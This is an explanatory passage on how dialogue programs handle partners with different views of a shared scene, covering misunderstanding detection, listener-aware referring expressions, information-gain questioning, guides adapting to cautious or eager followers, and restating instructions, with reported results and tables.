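Separate readings clearly helped Gemma on this measure, but for GPT-5 the difference is one repair. Thirteen successes out of 13 are also compatible with a true detection rate of about 75%. More importantly, Zhu and colleagues do not report how many false alarms this combined method raised. Their "detection-to-repair rate" of 0.302 is 13 divided by the 43 misunderstandings, so unnecessary flags do not lower it, and a program that flagged all 200 expressions would get the same score.

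The measure also leaves out the misunderstandings where help would be most valuable. It covers only the 13 that the partners had repaired themselves, without any warning. The other 30 lasted longer, and the results do not include how many of them the program flagged.

Such a monitor requires a model to read each expression twice, and it adds a turn whenever it interrupts. It also needs both maps, so neither partner could run it alone. A coordinator that receives data from every agent could run it, but sending each agent the missing facts might work better. The giver can make the simpler check without help by looking for a second vast meadow on their own map before mentioning one. That check doesn't help when the largest block a speaker can see is smaller than one hidden behind the partition.

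### Choosing words that the partner can resolve

Before it speaks, a program can test whether a listener would understand its words. The OneCommon program by Fried and colleagues did this for the dot game in 2021. After each message from its partner, it worked through these steps:

- It found the referring expressions and matched them to dots in its own view.
- It updated its memory of which dots the players had mentioned.
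- It decided whether it could confirm that it saw them.
- It proposed several sets of dots to mention next, with several descriptions of each.
- It chose the best combination of dots and words.

For the last step, the program multiplied three probabilities, each raised to a power that set its importance:

P(dots)^*a* × P(words | dots)^*b* × P(dots | words)^*c*

The first two favour dots worth mentioning and natural descriptions of them. The third uses the program's own ability to interpret words to favour descriptions that let a listener identify the intended dots. When two copies of the program played together and shared four dots, this step raised their success rate from 58.5% to 62.4%.

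The program had to model the listener using only its own view, so "the largest dot" passes the test whenever one dot is clearly the largest in that view, even if the partner sees a larger one. Fried and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation and suggest that later systems infer the partner's view.

Chiu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue*, built a program that does so. For each of its seven dots, it estimates whether the partner can see it too. GPT-4 translates the partner's message into computer code that finds the matching dots, and the program updates its estimates. It then chooses the question with the greatest *expected information gain*:

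gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the possible answers

A yes-or-no question can reduce uncertainty most, by up to one bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the program already assigns one answer a 90% probability, the question can reduce uncertainty by at most 0.47 bits. The program stops asking and selects a dot when it estimates its chance of success at over 80%.

| Partner of a human player | Success with four shared dots | Turns per game | Words per message from the human |
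|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues' program | 68.8% | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Fried and colleagues' program | 55.6% | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Another person | 67.6% | 5.0 | 15.1 |

The newer program did about as well as a human partner but needed nearly three more turns per game. People answered its questions briefly, so they volunteered less in each message. When GPT-4 played with a copy of itself without the planning program, it succeeded in only 19% of games, even though these games averaged more than nine turns. The copies tended to agree on a dot without checking it properly.

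This program keeps track of what its partner might not see, so it can ask useful questions even if the partner has no doubts. It still has trouble with words such as "small" that depend on a comparison set. It treats a dot as small if its size is below a fixed value, so it can misinterpret a partner who is comparing the dots in view, and then update its estimates from that mistake.

### Adapting to different followers

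How much a speaker should say also depends on what the listener does when nobody speaks. Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024), in *Learning Communication Policies for Different Follower Behaviors in a Collaborative Reference Game*, trained guides to direct a follower to one of several puzzle pieces. The guide saw the whole 21-by-21 board. The follower saw only the 11-by-11 area around its position and could not speak. A cautious follower waited to be told to take a piece, while an eager one searched and took pieces on its own initiative.

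The guides learned by trial and error from a score that rewarded the right piece and penalised time and speech. Silence counted as no effort, "yes" or "no" as 1 unit, a direction as 1.1 and a description as 1.2. A description improves the expected score if it saves more than 1.2 steps or raises the chance of success by more than about 0.9 percentage points. The guides still had reason to talk often, because the penalty for speech was small compared with the loss from a mistake.

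| | Cautious follower | Eager follower |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a trained guide | 94% | 91% |
| Steps on which the guide stayed silent | 27% | 34% |
| Average effort per game | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| Success if the guide described the target at every step | 0% | 75% |
| Success if the guide never spoke | 0% | 23% |

Constantly describing the piece failed with the cautious follower because that follower found the piece but was never told to take it. The trained guides learned to give that instruction. They also spoke less to eager followers, and some learned to say "not this piece" when an eager follower headed for the wrong one. The guides saw every move, so they could correct the mistake without waiting for a question.

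Sadler and colleagues trained a separate guide for each kind of follower and tested it with that same kind. Their results do not show whether a guide could recognise an unfamiliar follower and adjust during a game. The guide also saw everything the follower saw, so it never had to allow for an object visible only to the follower.

In the block task of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, where "blue" could mean a plain or a striped block, the learner adjusted to its teacher during training. Of the 14 possible instructions, 8 fitted a single goal, and a careful teacher used only those. Such a teacher and a learner that adapted eventually stopped misunderstanding each other, while learners that took instructions literally kept making errors at a steady rate.

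The learner restated every instruction before acting, which added one message each time. A routine restatement can catch a mistake even when the learner is certain and so would not have asked a question. But the restatement can be ambiguous too. If the teacher means the plain blue block and the learner has the striped one in mind, both may accept "Put blue next to red", while "Put striped next to red" would expose the mistake.

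The same reasoning applies when partners have different views. A listener who replies "the largest block, okay" gives the speaker no new information. If she replies "the 8 cm block, okay", a speaker who sees only the 4 and 6 cm blocks can tell that something is wrong.
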